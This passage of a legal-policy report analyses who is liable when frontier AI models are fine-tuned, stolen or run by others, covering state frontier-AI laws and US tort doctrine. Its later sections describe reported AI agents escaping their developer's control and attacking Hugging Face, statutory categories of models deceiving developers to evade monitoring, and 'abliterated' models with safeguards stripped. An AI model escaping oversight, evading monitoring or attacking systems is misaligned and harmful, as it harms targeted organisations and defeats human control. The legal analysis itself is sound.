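The committee had a similar doubt. The June version made the original developer responsible for its model's safety until somebody else had fine-tuned it with nearly a third of the original compute. The committee wrote that "it is not clear that this is possible". It cited leaked specifications, which it said might be unreliable, suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (small fragments of text). OpenAI said that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly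 200,000 tokens. The original training would have used about 65 million times as many.

The committee responded by letting a state body update the thresholds from 2027, and the final bill kept a version of this. But a lower threshold would have classed more small adapters as developers, and a higher one would have left the original developer responsible for bigger changes.

There were also good arguments for the bill. Its supporters included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a sponsor, and the committee, which said that the bill's risk assessments broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. The compute threshold was about ten times what any existing model had used. The developer's main duty was originally to provide "reasonable assurance" that its models would not pose an unreasonable risk. The legislature later softened this to taking "reasonable care" to avoid producing models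 that would. A developer that had tested the effects of tampering with its model could have argued that it had taken reasonable care, even if a downloaded copy later caused a disaster.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His concerns included which models it covered, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024). He agreed that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but said regulation should follow evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). He then set up a working group, whose June 2025 report became the basis for a narrower bill, SB 53.

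### Who is a frontier developer under SB 53

SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and has applied since January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law covers "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Unlike SB 1047, it sets no minimum training cost.

The law defines a *frontier developer* as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 FLOP to do it. A *large frontier developer* also had, together with its affiliates, revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The developer in the example exceeds both thresholds, so it is a large frontier developer.

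The adapter's position depends on how the law counts compute. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes frontier developers as entities that "trained or initiated the training" of high-compute models. Fine-tuning is a kind of training, so the adapter might qualify on that phrase alone. A model's compute includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The adapter's version took 1.2×10^26 FLOP to train, plus 10^21 for the adapter's own fine-tuning, so it is arguably a frontier model in its own right.

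But the adapter is probably not a frontier developer, because the definition depends on how much compute "the person" used, and the adapter used only 10^21 FLOP. A broader reading would require every hobbyist who fine-tunes a published frontier model to publish a transparency report. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which supports the narrower reading.

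The same reading excludes some much bigger adapters. A company that spent 5×10^25 FLOP modifying the developer's model would be a provider under the EU guidelines and would probably have been a developer under SB 1047, but it is not a frontier developer under SB 53. If one company trains a model with 8×10^25 FLOP and another adds 4×10^25, the total is 1.2×10^26, but neither company used more than 10^26, so apparently nobody would have a frontier developer's duties for that model.

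The hospital hasn't trained anything, and it doesn't "deploy" the model in the law's sense, which is to make a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Under California law, unlike EU law, deploying is something a supplier does. Publishing weights clearly fits this definition, so a developer cannot avoid the duties by letting people download its model instead of hosting it.

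### What SB 53 asks of the developer

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must include the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use and a way to contact the developer. A nurse who notices that the hospital's tool is misjudging patients could therefore contact the developer if she knew which model the tool used.

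Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, protect their unreleased weights and respond to critical safety incidents. In their transparency reports, they must summarise their risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

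*Catastrophic risk* has a narrow meaning. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
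- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 doesn't prohibit the release of a dangerous model or require a shutdown capability. The Assembly committee proposed that developers disclose whether they could shut down the models they controlled, but the proposal did not become law.

The framework could still have some effect on published models. A July 2025 draft required developers to describe their incident response procedures only "to the extent that" they controlled the model. The final law has no such limit, so a developer's framework apparently has to cover its published models too. However, the law leaves the content largely to the company. A company that lists an email address and promises to post warnings may have described its approach adequately.

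A large developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework. This gives it a reason to promise little about copies it can't see. If it promises to look for dangerous modified versions and then stops, it breaks the law, but a competitor that never made the promise does not.

SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, that is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. SB 1047 could have cost the same company far more, but only for violations linked to harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 also requires smaller frontier developers to publish transparency reports and report incidents, but it sets no fine for those that don't.

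### What a developer must report about a copy it cannot see

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" involving one of its frontier models to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. There are four kinds:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or theft of a model's weights, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has actually happened
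- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, and the law does not require the developer to look for incidents in other people's copies. Even if the hospital told the developer everything, the patient's injury probably wouldn't qualify.

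The adapter had permission to change the published weights, so there was no unauthorised modification. If the licence had prohibited removing safeguards, and somebody removed them anyway and the modified model then injured a person, the developer might have to report the incident, because the modification was arguably unauthorised. A developer with a completely permissive licence would not have to report the same injury under this heading. This argument is open to challenge because the law does not specify whether breaking a licence makes a modification unauthorised.

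One injured patient is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk. Even if the tool injured 60 patients in one incident, that would not qualify, because a faulty ranking is not weapons assistance, a cyberattack, a crime or an attempt to evade control.

Whether the developer has *lost control* of a copy that it chose to give away is less clear. If it has, it must report every injury that a published frontier model causes, once it finds out. The phrase more likely means that a model has escaped human control, because the definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model evading "its frontier developer or user". The hospital still controls its tool and can turn it off. But the law does not define loss of control, so a cautious developer might report a serious injury anyway.

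Deception is unlikely to be an issue with a copy the developer cannot reach. The law covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, and the developer has neither on the hospital's servers.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. This duty doesn't extend to warning the adapter or the hospital. If the developer publishes corrected weights, it may have to publish a new transparency report with them, but it doesn't have to contact people still using the old weights.

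### When thieves take the weights

Under SB 53, a developer does not have to report the theft of its weights until the theft results in death or bodily injury. Even then, the developer may have no way to connect the injury to the stolen copy.

California considered stricter rules than those in the final version of SB 53. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft of a covered model's weights demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had used them. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have made any theft of a foundation model's weights reportable, even if no one was injured. The final version is also weaker than the EU's approach, in which the AI Office treats the theft itself as a serious incident.

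The 24-hour rule doesn't close the gap, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. If a developer learned that thieves were about to use its model in an attack, SB 53 would not require it to tell anyone until somebody was hurt. Most developers would presumably call the police anyway, and other laws may require them to report a data breach.

Financial damage alone usually doesn't trigger the duty to report either. Suppose criminals use a stolen model to carry out a cyberattack that costs businesses $900 million but injures nobody. The developer doesn't have to report it, because the damage is below $1 billion. If the attack cost $2 billion, the developer would have to report it only if the model had acted without meaningful human oversight, and not if the criminals had directed it closely.

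Requiring an injury before a theft must be reported seems hard to justify, although there is a reasonable argument for waiting. Companies may need time to investigate a suspected theft, and the state can do little about a file on an unknown computer. But the state could warn likely targets and help find the thief, and both are more useful before an attack. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are also exempt from California's public records law, so an early report need not alert the thief.

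The state might still learn about a theft in other ways. SB 53 protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A large developer's framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased weights, so a theft could reveal that the company had not followed its framework.

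### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, having already negotiated changes to it. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendment replaced the original text with a version much closer to California's law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's statement that collective safety will depend partly on frontier developers "taking due care".

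Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which copies California's definitions of a catastrophic risk and a critical safety incident almost word for word. In Illinois, as in California, a stolen model is therefore reportable only after a death or injury.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
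| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 |
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers, with more for large ones | Frontier developers, with more for large ones | Frontier developers, with more for large ones |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year, for large developers |
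| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Lower than in the original bill | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Clear duties for the adapter or hospital in the example | None | None | None |

The Illinois reporting deadline is stricter than California's in another way. The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to have a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so a convincing email from a customer could start them before the developer has confirmed anything. As in California, the developer does not have to look for that information.

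Illinois law also leaves slightly more room to argue that an adapter is a frontier developer. Its definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for such a model, but unlike California's, it does not expressly refer to the computing power that person used. The specifications include compute from the original training run, so a regulator could try to add the developer's compute to the adapter's. The more natural reading is still that the person must have used that much compute in their own training.

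Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The audit covers the developer's framework, transparency reports and internal controls. An auditor might find that a developer had ignored its plan for responding to incidents in published models. The auditor has no right to inspect the hospital's tool, and would learn about it only if the developer had a record of it.

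Another Illinois rule comes closer to covering the hospital. From January 2027, a large frontier developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that includes details such as its owners and contacts. In the Senate's version of the bill, the penalty clause applied to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state without a current disclosure. That wording could cover a hospital that runs a modified copy of a frontier model, because the hospital arguably operates the model and the developer might never have filed.

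Lawmakers probably did not mean to fine the hospital. The clause refers to a disclosure "as required by this Section", and only large frontier developers have to file one. The fine of $1,000 a day is for failing to file or to correct false information, and the hospital isn't required to do either.

A developer can't easily avoid these laws by staying out of the three states. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, they apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users there. This would include anyone who publishes a frontier model's weights for download. New York's law applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, so a copy running in a New York hospital may bring the model under the law, though the duties still fall on its developer. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI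 Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect created a national standard, unless federal law overrides it.

### What the laws leave unassigned

Suppose the example hospital is in Illinois and the patient is injured in 2028, when all of the state's rules apply. The developer has published a framework, paid for an audit and filed its disclosure statement. If it learns about the fault from a researcher and does nothing, it has probably not broken SB 315.

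The adapter knows which hospital has the tool, but the state law doesn't require it to warn the hospital or supply a repair. The hospital can turn the tool off at any time, but the law doesn't require it to, or to tell the developer or the state what happened. If the hospital ran the tool on a cloud company's machines, the cloud company would have no duty to stop the tool either.

Anyone, including a nurse, can report a critical safety incident to the state. But the patient's injury probably isn't one, and the Illinois agency has to review only the reports that come from developers. California's law is similar. Neither law lets the agency that receives the reports order a hospital to shut down a tool.

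These laws help the rejected job applicant even less, because they address catastrophic risks and discrimination is not one. The Legal Examiner notes that SB 315 does not let injured people sue, so they must rely on existing law such as product liability, negligence and medical malpractice. A hospital has duties of care under that existing law whether or not it uses AI.

The gap is wider for models just below the training-compute threshold. A company that publishes a model trained with 9×10^25 FLOP has no duties under SB 53 or SB 315, even if the model is as dangerous as one trained with slightly more. California's legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future, and that it might then need to pass another law.

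### Should the duties reach deployers and hosts?

Lawmakers had practical reasons to regulate only developers, because frontier developers are few, easy to find, and able to test a model before anybody else has it. According to Crowell & Moring, only a few models today were trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, although analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of organisations using copies of those models could be thousands of times larger.

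The best argument for including deployers is that they see what goes wrong. A developer must report incidents it discovers, but when a hospital runs a downloaded model, the hospital will usually discover them first. Requiring professional users to report the most serious incidents would give states information they can't get from the developer. It would need little new administration, because the states already have reporting channels open to the public.

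Deployers and hosts can also stop a copy when the developer can't, and Reed and colleagues see this as a reason to give them at least some duties. There are precedents for such duties in the EU's AI Act, which covers deployers, and in SB 1047, which covered some cloud companies.

The case against binding organisations that use AI, such as hospitals, is that these laws address catastrophes, which a hospital is not well placed to assess. It can tell that a tool is ranking patients badly, but not whether the same model could help someone make a biological weapon. The hospital may not know whether the law would apply to it, because the vendor might not say which model the tool uses or how much compute went into training it. California's criteria for updating its definitions favour simple ones that people can apply before they train or deploy a model.

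Adding deployers to these laws would also do nothing for the injured patient unless lawmakers changed the definition of an incident. If any serious injury counted as an incident, the laws would become general safety laws for AI products, and hospitals would have to follow them alongside existing medical rules.

A duty on hosts would miss most dangerous copies if it used a threshold like SB 1047's, because running a copy takes far less computing power than training a model. A much lower threshold would require cloud companies to monitor what thousands of ordinary customers are running, which raises concerns about privacy and confidential business data. A thief or someone planning an attack could also avoid the duty by running the model on their own hardware.

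A narrower option would avoid most of these problems. States could require a host to suspend a specific copy when a state agency notifies it of a serious danger, and require professional deployers to report incidents that meet the existing definitions. Hosts wouldn't need to monitor their customers, and a hospital wouldn't need to assess catastrophic risk in advance. The state should send the notice, not the developer, because a developer could use safety as an excuse to cut off a customer it was in dispute with. The agency would also need to consider the effects of suspending a copy, just as SB 1047 would have required developers to consider how a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

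## Lawsuits and bills in the United States over copies run by others

The frontier laws do not compensate the injured patient in the invented example, so in the United States the patient would have to rely on tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful injuries. State judges made most of these rules, which vary by state. Suing the hospital would be fairly simple, and suing the adapter not much harder. Suing the developer would be more difficult, because the tool ran on a stranger's machine after another company had changed the model.

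No American court appears to have decided whether a developer that publishes a model's weights is liable for harm caused by copies that others run. Most of the recent suits concern chatbots that the defendants operate, so lawyers would have to argue from older cases about factory machines, meat grinders and stolen trucks.

### What a developer owes to strangers

To win a negligence claim, the patient would have to prove duty, breach, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026).

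Duty is often the easiest of these to prove after a physical injury. A California Legislature bill analysis quotes the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries resulting from their "want of ordinary care or skill". The developer would have to persuade a judge to make an exception for companies that publish weights, perhaps by arguing that they would otherwise face claims from an unlimited number of strangers.

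Courts often test for breach with a formula that the federal judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant was careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose a $300,000 test would have caught a fault that had a 2% chance of causing $50 million of injuries across all the copies. The expected loss is $1 million, so skipping the test was careless. Nobody can put reliable numbers on a new model, but the formula implies that losing control of copies justifies more testing before release, because a fault the developer can't correct later has a larger expected loss.

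Publishing the weights helps the patient prove factual causation. An expert can download the original weights, run them on the patient's records and compare the result with the adapter's version. If both rank the patient too low, the fault was probably there before the fine-tuning. With a hosted model, the expert would need the developer's cooperation to run this comparison.

The remaining connection depends largely on foreseeability. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. An AI agent's unpredictability is therefore part of the foreseeable risk and does not excuse the company that deployed it. The same reasoning should apply to a developer. It would be enough that the developer could foresee that companies would build its model into medical tools and that the model might misjudge sick people, even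 if it could not foresee this hospital or this ranking. A warning against medical use would help the developer show that it had been careful, but would also show that it had foreseen the danger.

### When a later act breaks the chain

The developer would argue that the adapter's fine-tuning, or the hospital's decision to rely on the tool, was a *superseding cause*, a later act that releases an earlier wrongdoer from liability.

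The American Law Institute publishes Restatements, which are influential summaries of the common law. Under its second Restatement of Torts, another person's later act, even a crime, does not release a defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made the defendant's conduct careless.

If someone removes a published model's safeguards and uses it to hurt people, the victims could argue that the developer was careless to publish weights whose safeguards anyone could easily remove. The developer cannot then use the removal as an excuse, because it is the danger the victims are complaining about. The thousands of "abliterated" models on Hugging Face would be evidence that the developer knew what would happen. But the victims would also have to show that a careful developer would have acted differently, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The developer could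 reply that the culprit would otherwise have used another company's public model, an argument that gets stronger as more comparable models become available.

Ordinary carelessness by an adapter rarely breaks the chain of causation, because developers can expect adapters to make mistakes. A court would be more willing to treat a hospital's decision to keep using the tool as a superseding cause if the hospital had read the developer's warning about this exact fault. American law therefore gives developers a reason to keep in touch with the people who download their models, while the EU's control test may count such contact against the developer.

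The closest California precedents for stolen weights involve stolen vehicles. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the state's Supreme Court held that a car owner who left the key in the ignition ordinarily owed no duty to someone the thief injured. In *Palma v. U.S. Industrial Fasteners* (1984), the court revived a claim against a company that had left a large truck unlocked overnight in a high-crime area with the keys inside. A laboratory with poor security looks more like the truck company, because frontier weights attract skilled thieves and can do unusual damage. The victim would still have to prove that the harmful copy was the stolen one.

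### Component makers

Strict product liability applies only to products, and American courts have long been reluctant to treat information as one. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a federal appeals court rejected a product liability claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide. The court suggested that software might count as a product.

Hilbert (2026) reports in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* that most courts now examine individual design features of digital services, but at least one has treated an entire AI chatbot as a product. In that case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued over her 14-year-old son's suicide.

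A developer that publishes weights would say that it supplied only a component. Under the American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement on product liability, a component maker is liable in either of these situations:

- The component was itself defective, and the defect caused the harm.
- The maker took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product, and this made the product defective and caused the harm.

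The Restatement's commentary adds that a basic raw material such as sand cannot have a defective design. The developer would want a court to treat its model as a raw material that the adapter chose to use for emergency medicine. Unlike sand, however, a model is designed, and its behaviour depends on thousands of the developer's decisions. Hilbert mainly argues that human intentions shape every layer of an AI system. He assigns the training objective and the training data mainly to the developer, and the choice of audience and safeguards to the company that deploys the system.

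The second situation will rarely arise with published weights, because the developer may never hear from the adapter. It could arise if the developer's engineers helped build the hospital tool. In *Garcia*, the judge let a component-maker claim against Google go ahead because the mother alleged that Google had taken a substantial part in integrating its model into the chatbot. This early ruling did not decide whether her allegations were true.

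### Products that somebody has altered

Under the traditional rule, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user "without substantial change". States disagree about how much this protects sellers.

New York's highest court gave manufacturers strong protection in *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980). A factory had cut a hole in the safety guard of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand after reaching through it. The court held that the manufacturer did not have to design a guard that customers could not defeat, even though there was evidence that it knew about the holes.

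The same court later limited that protection. In *Lopez v. Precision Papers* (1986), it held that a jury could find that a manufacturer had purposely made its forklift usable without the detachable overhead guard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), it held that the manufacturer of a meat grinder could still be liable for failing to warn users about the danger, even though somebody had removed the guard.

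A model's trained refusals are like a safety guard that anyone holding the weights can remove. Published weights seem closer to the forklift than to the moulding machine, because developers usually publish weights so that others can change them.

Under California's standard jury instruction, alteration is a complete defence only if the change was so "highly extraordinary" that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. Fine-tuning a published model is ordinary, so the defence would probably fail, although the jury could still assign part of the blame to whoever fine-tuned it. A North Carolina statute protects the manufacturer if someone else's alteration was a proximate cause of the injury, unless the alteration followed the manufacturer's instructions or had its express consent. As under the EU directive, it is unsettled whether an open-weight licence counts as express consent.

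### The patient's claim against the developer

Suppose the hospital is in California. The patient's chances against the developer depend on where the fault began.

| Origin of the fault | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the published weights | Strong if reasonable testing would have found it | Strong if the court treats weights as a product or component |
| The adapter's own mistake in fine-tuning | Weak, because the developer did nothing careless | Weak, because the component was sound |
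| Weights that lose their safeguards unusually easily | Possible if a careful developer would have prevented this or warned adapters | Possible as a design defect or a failure to warn |
| Nobody can tell | Weak, because the patient has the burden of proof | Weak against the developer, stronger against the adapter |

The adapter sold the whole tool, so if the tool counts as a product, the patient can recover from the adapter without showing which company introduced the defect. California courts generally treat hospitals as service providers, not product sellers, so the claim against the hospital would be for malpractice.

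If the jury finds several of them negligent, California makes them jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, but each pays only its own share of non-economic losses such as pain. Take the $10 million award from the first section, with the developer 20% to blame, the adapter 50% and the hospital 30%. Suppose that $6 million is economic and the adapter is bankrupt. The patient can collect the full $6 million from either the developer or the hospital. The developer also owes $0.8 million of the remaining $4 million and the hospital $1.2 million, so the patient receives $8 million. If the hospital couldn't pay either, the developer would owe $6.8 million despite being only 20% to blame. California also caps non-economic damages for malpractice, which could reduce the hospital's part.

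A developer that learns about the fault after release may have a new duty to warn people. Under the 1998 Restatement, a seller must give a warning after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. This depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify the people who need warning and reach them effectively, and whether the risk is serious enough to justify the effort. Anonymous downloads make users hard to identify, but posting a notice on the download page takes little effort, so a developer would have a poor excuse for not doing it. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, probably would not penalise a developer for failing to post one.

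The Restatement generally doesn't require a recall unless the government orders one or the seller has promised one. But in California, a jury can find that failing to recall or repair a product was negligent. A recall of published weights would involve the same limited steps as a recall under the EU AI Act.

The rejected job applicant has no physical injury, so discrimination law is more useful than product liability, which offers little help. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court allowed a claim that a company selling AI screening software had acted as the employers' agent. As Blycha and colleagues note, the court only let the claim go forward, and Hilbert is mistaken in writing that it held the company liable. The theory would apply more easily to the adapter than to the developer, because employers hand the screening work to the company that sells the tool.

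### California's ban on blaming the machine

In October 2025 California's governor signed AB 316, which since 1 January 2026 has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm by itself. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" and referred to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

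Under the rule, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The definition of AI in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments, which includes the hospital's tool. The developer, the adapter and the hospital would all lose the defence, because they respectively developed, modified and used the tool.

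AB 316 does not make any of them liable. The patient must still prove every element of the claim, and the defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity. Lawmakers amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

The developer could therefore tell the jury that the adapter's fine-tuning caused the fault or that the hospital ignored a warning, but not that nobody is to blame because the model ranked the patient on its own. A more difficult case is a developer who argues that nobody could have predicted what the model did. The law allows evidence about foreseeability, but this argument comes very close to the autonomy defence. If judges follow the approach Blycha and colleagues describe and ask only whether the kind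 of harm was foreseeable, the argument will rarely succeed.

Courts probably would not have accepted the autonomy defence anyway. Blycha and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But AB 316 also keeps the argument from jurors, who may find it more persuasive than judges do.

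### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the July attack on Hugging Face. The case tests whether a developer is legally responsible for acts it did not order, though it does not concern copies run by others, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. According to the complaint, OpenAI had removed safeguards for testing, missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state rejects the description of the AI as "rogue" and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable"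 because OpenAI chose to test models it knew were dangerous, and did so in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

OpenAI has described the same events differently. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that the company called the attack evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI said this as a public warning, not as a legal defence. If it did use it as a defence, the state would probably cite AB 316, though the complaint's caption names only the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. OpenAI might reply that AB 316 covers harm "to the plaintiff" and that the plaintiff here, the state, wasn't hacked.

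OpenAI's spokesperson said that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI could use this point to argue that it was no more careless than its competitors, but the state could cite the statement as evidence that the danger was foreseeable.

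The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that the "more than 80" incidents in the complaint are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not separately confirmed cyberattacks. If the court counted 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting every customer whom OpenAI allegedly misled would make them far larger.

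Under the nuisance claim, the court would have to decide whether OpenAI's testing put the public at an unreasonable risk. If the claim succeeds, California or another state might bring the same claim against a developer that publishes dangerous weights. Courts have disagreed on whether a company can be liable for a nuisance after it has lost control of the product. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes, decades after they had sold the paint. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against the opioid maker Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company did not control its drugs after selling them.

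No court had ruled on either of California's claims when IBTimes UK reported the filing, and nothing suggests that one had by early December.

OpenAI faces several other suits over ChatGPT, which it also runs itself. Florida's complaint of 1 June includes claims of negligence and strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October, alleging that the company designed ChatGPT in ways that exposed children and other vulnerable people to serious risks (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*, 2026). Late in November OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss claims over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing that established law does not recognise them (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026). The Florida cases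 could show whether American courts will apply product liability to a language model and whether they will treat a user's crime as a superseding cause. Neither case would settle who is liable when another company runs the model.

### How jurors divide the blame

An AI system cannot be a defendant, so jurors who think it was partly at fault have to assign its share of the blame elsewhere. Nguyen and colleagues tested where that blame goes. They recruited 199 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research platform, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Each participant judged two of four short scenarios, which involved a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data.

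Participants in the experiment first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI cannot bear legal fault and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Finally, participants learned about rules on fault and compensation and repeated the task with a calculator that showed how much each party would pay.

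In the first phase, 69 of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both stories (36%) blamed the AI at least once. Participants blamed the AI more often in the stories where the company had helped cause the harm. The AI received some blame in 40% of the answers about the manuscript and 37% of those about the lost data, but only 16% for the kidnapping and under 10% for the weight-loss plan.

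Three participants who gave identical answers about the leaked manuscript at first then moved the AI's 15% in different ways:

| Answer | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three participants, first phase | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Participant 167, second phase | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Participant 099, second phase | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Participant 033, second phase | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

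Participant 167 gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the company. Participant 099 raised everyone else's share in proportion, and participant 033 moved blame from both the AI and the company to the two people. If the victim had lost $100,000 and the court deducted the victim's share of the blame, the victim would recover $90,000, $88,000 and $75,000 under these answers, respectively. In a state where a victim with any fault recovers nothing, the victim would get nothing under all three.

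The researchers call this movement "blame leakage", and its size depends on the baseline. Compared with a baseline where the company absorbs all of the AI's blame, 71 of 97 answers (73%) showed leakage to the victim, the user or both. Compared with one where everyone's blame rises in proportion, 26 of 95 (27%) did. The smaller figure seems the better guide to bias, because raising everyone's blame proportionally is a reasonable response. The larger figure matters to anyone who believes a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee.

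Learning the compensation rules rarely moved participants' answers across a threshold that would change who paid. The few whose answers did cross one explained the change without mentioning the rules or the money. The researchers propose making companies and people who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care jointly liable, so that victims would lose less when blame is misplaced.

The participants read brief stories online alone, with no lawyers, evidence or discussion among jurors, and only about a quarter of the answers blamed the AI at all. The study also treats the developer and the deployer as one company, on the reasoning that two corporations can divide the risk by contract. This makes sense for a business that buys access to a hosted model, but the adapter in the example downloaded the weights without negotiating anything. If jurors in that example blamed the AI, the study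 suggests that some of the blame could move to the hospital, whose staff used the tool. It can't show how the developer and the adapter would share the rest.

### Who should pay?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For AI models, this depends on the kind of fault. If 200 companies build on the same weights and a fault in those weights affects every product, the developer could find it with one $400,000 test, while the companies would spend $10 million if each ran its own $50,000 test. But if the fault appears only in emergency medicine, the company adapting the model for that use can test for it, while the developer would have to guess at thousands of uses. Once the fault is known, a hospital using the tool can prevent further injuries most cheaply by turning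 it off.

The party that can prevent harm most cheaply may have too little money for liability to deter it. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, described this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If the adapter's tool has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million injury, the expected loss is $100,000, so a $50,000 check that would remove the risk is worth doing. But an adapter with $1 million in assets cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10,000 and it has a financial reason to skip the check.

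Making a wealthy developer jointly liable would get the patient paid. Nguyen and colleagues quote a classic argument for this kind of rule by Justice Roger Traynor, who wrote in a 1944 California case that a manufacturer can insure against injuries and spread the cost among the public. A developer that sells access to its model can spread the cost by charging more, but one that gives its weights away must recover it from its other products.

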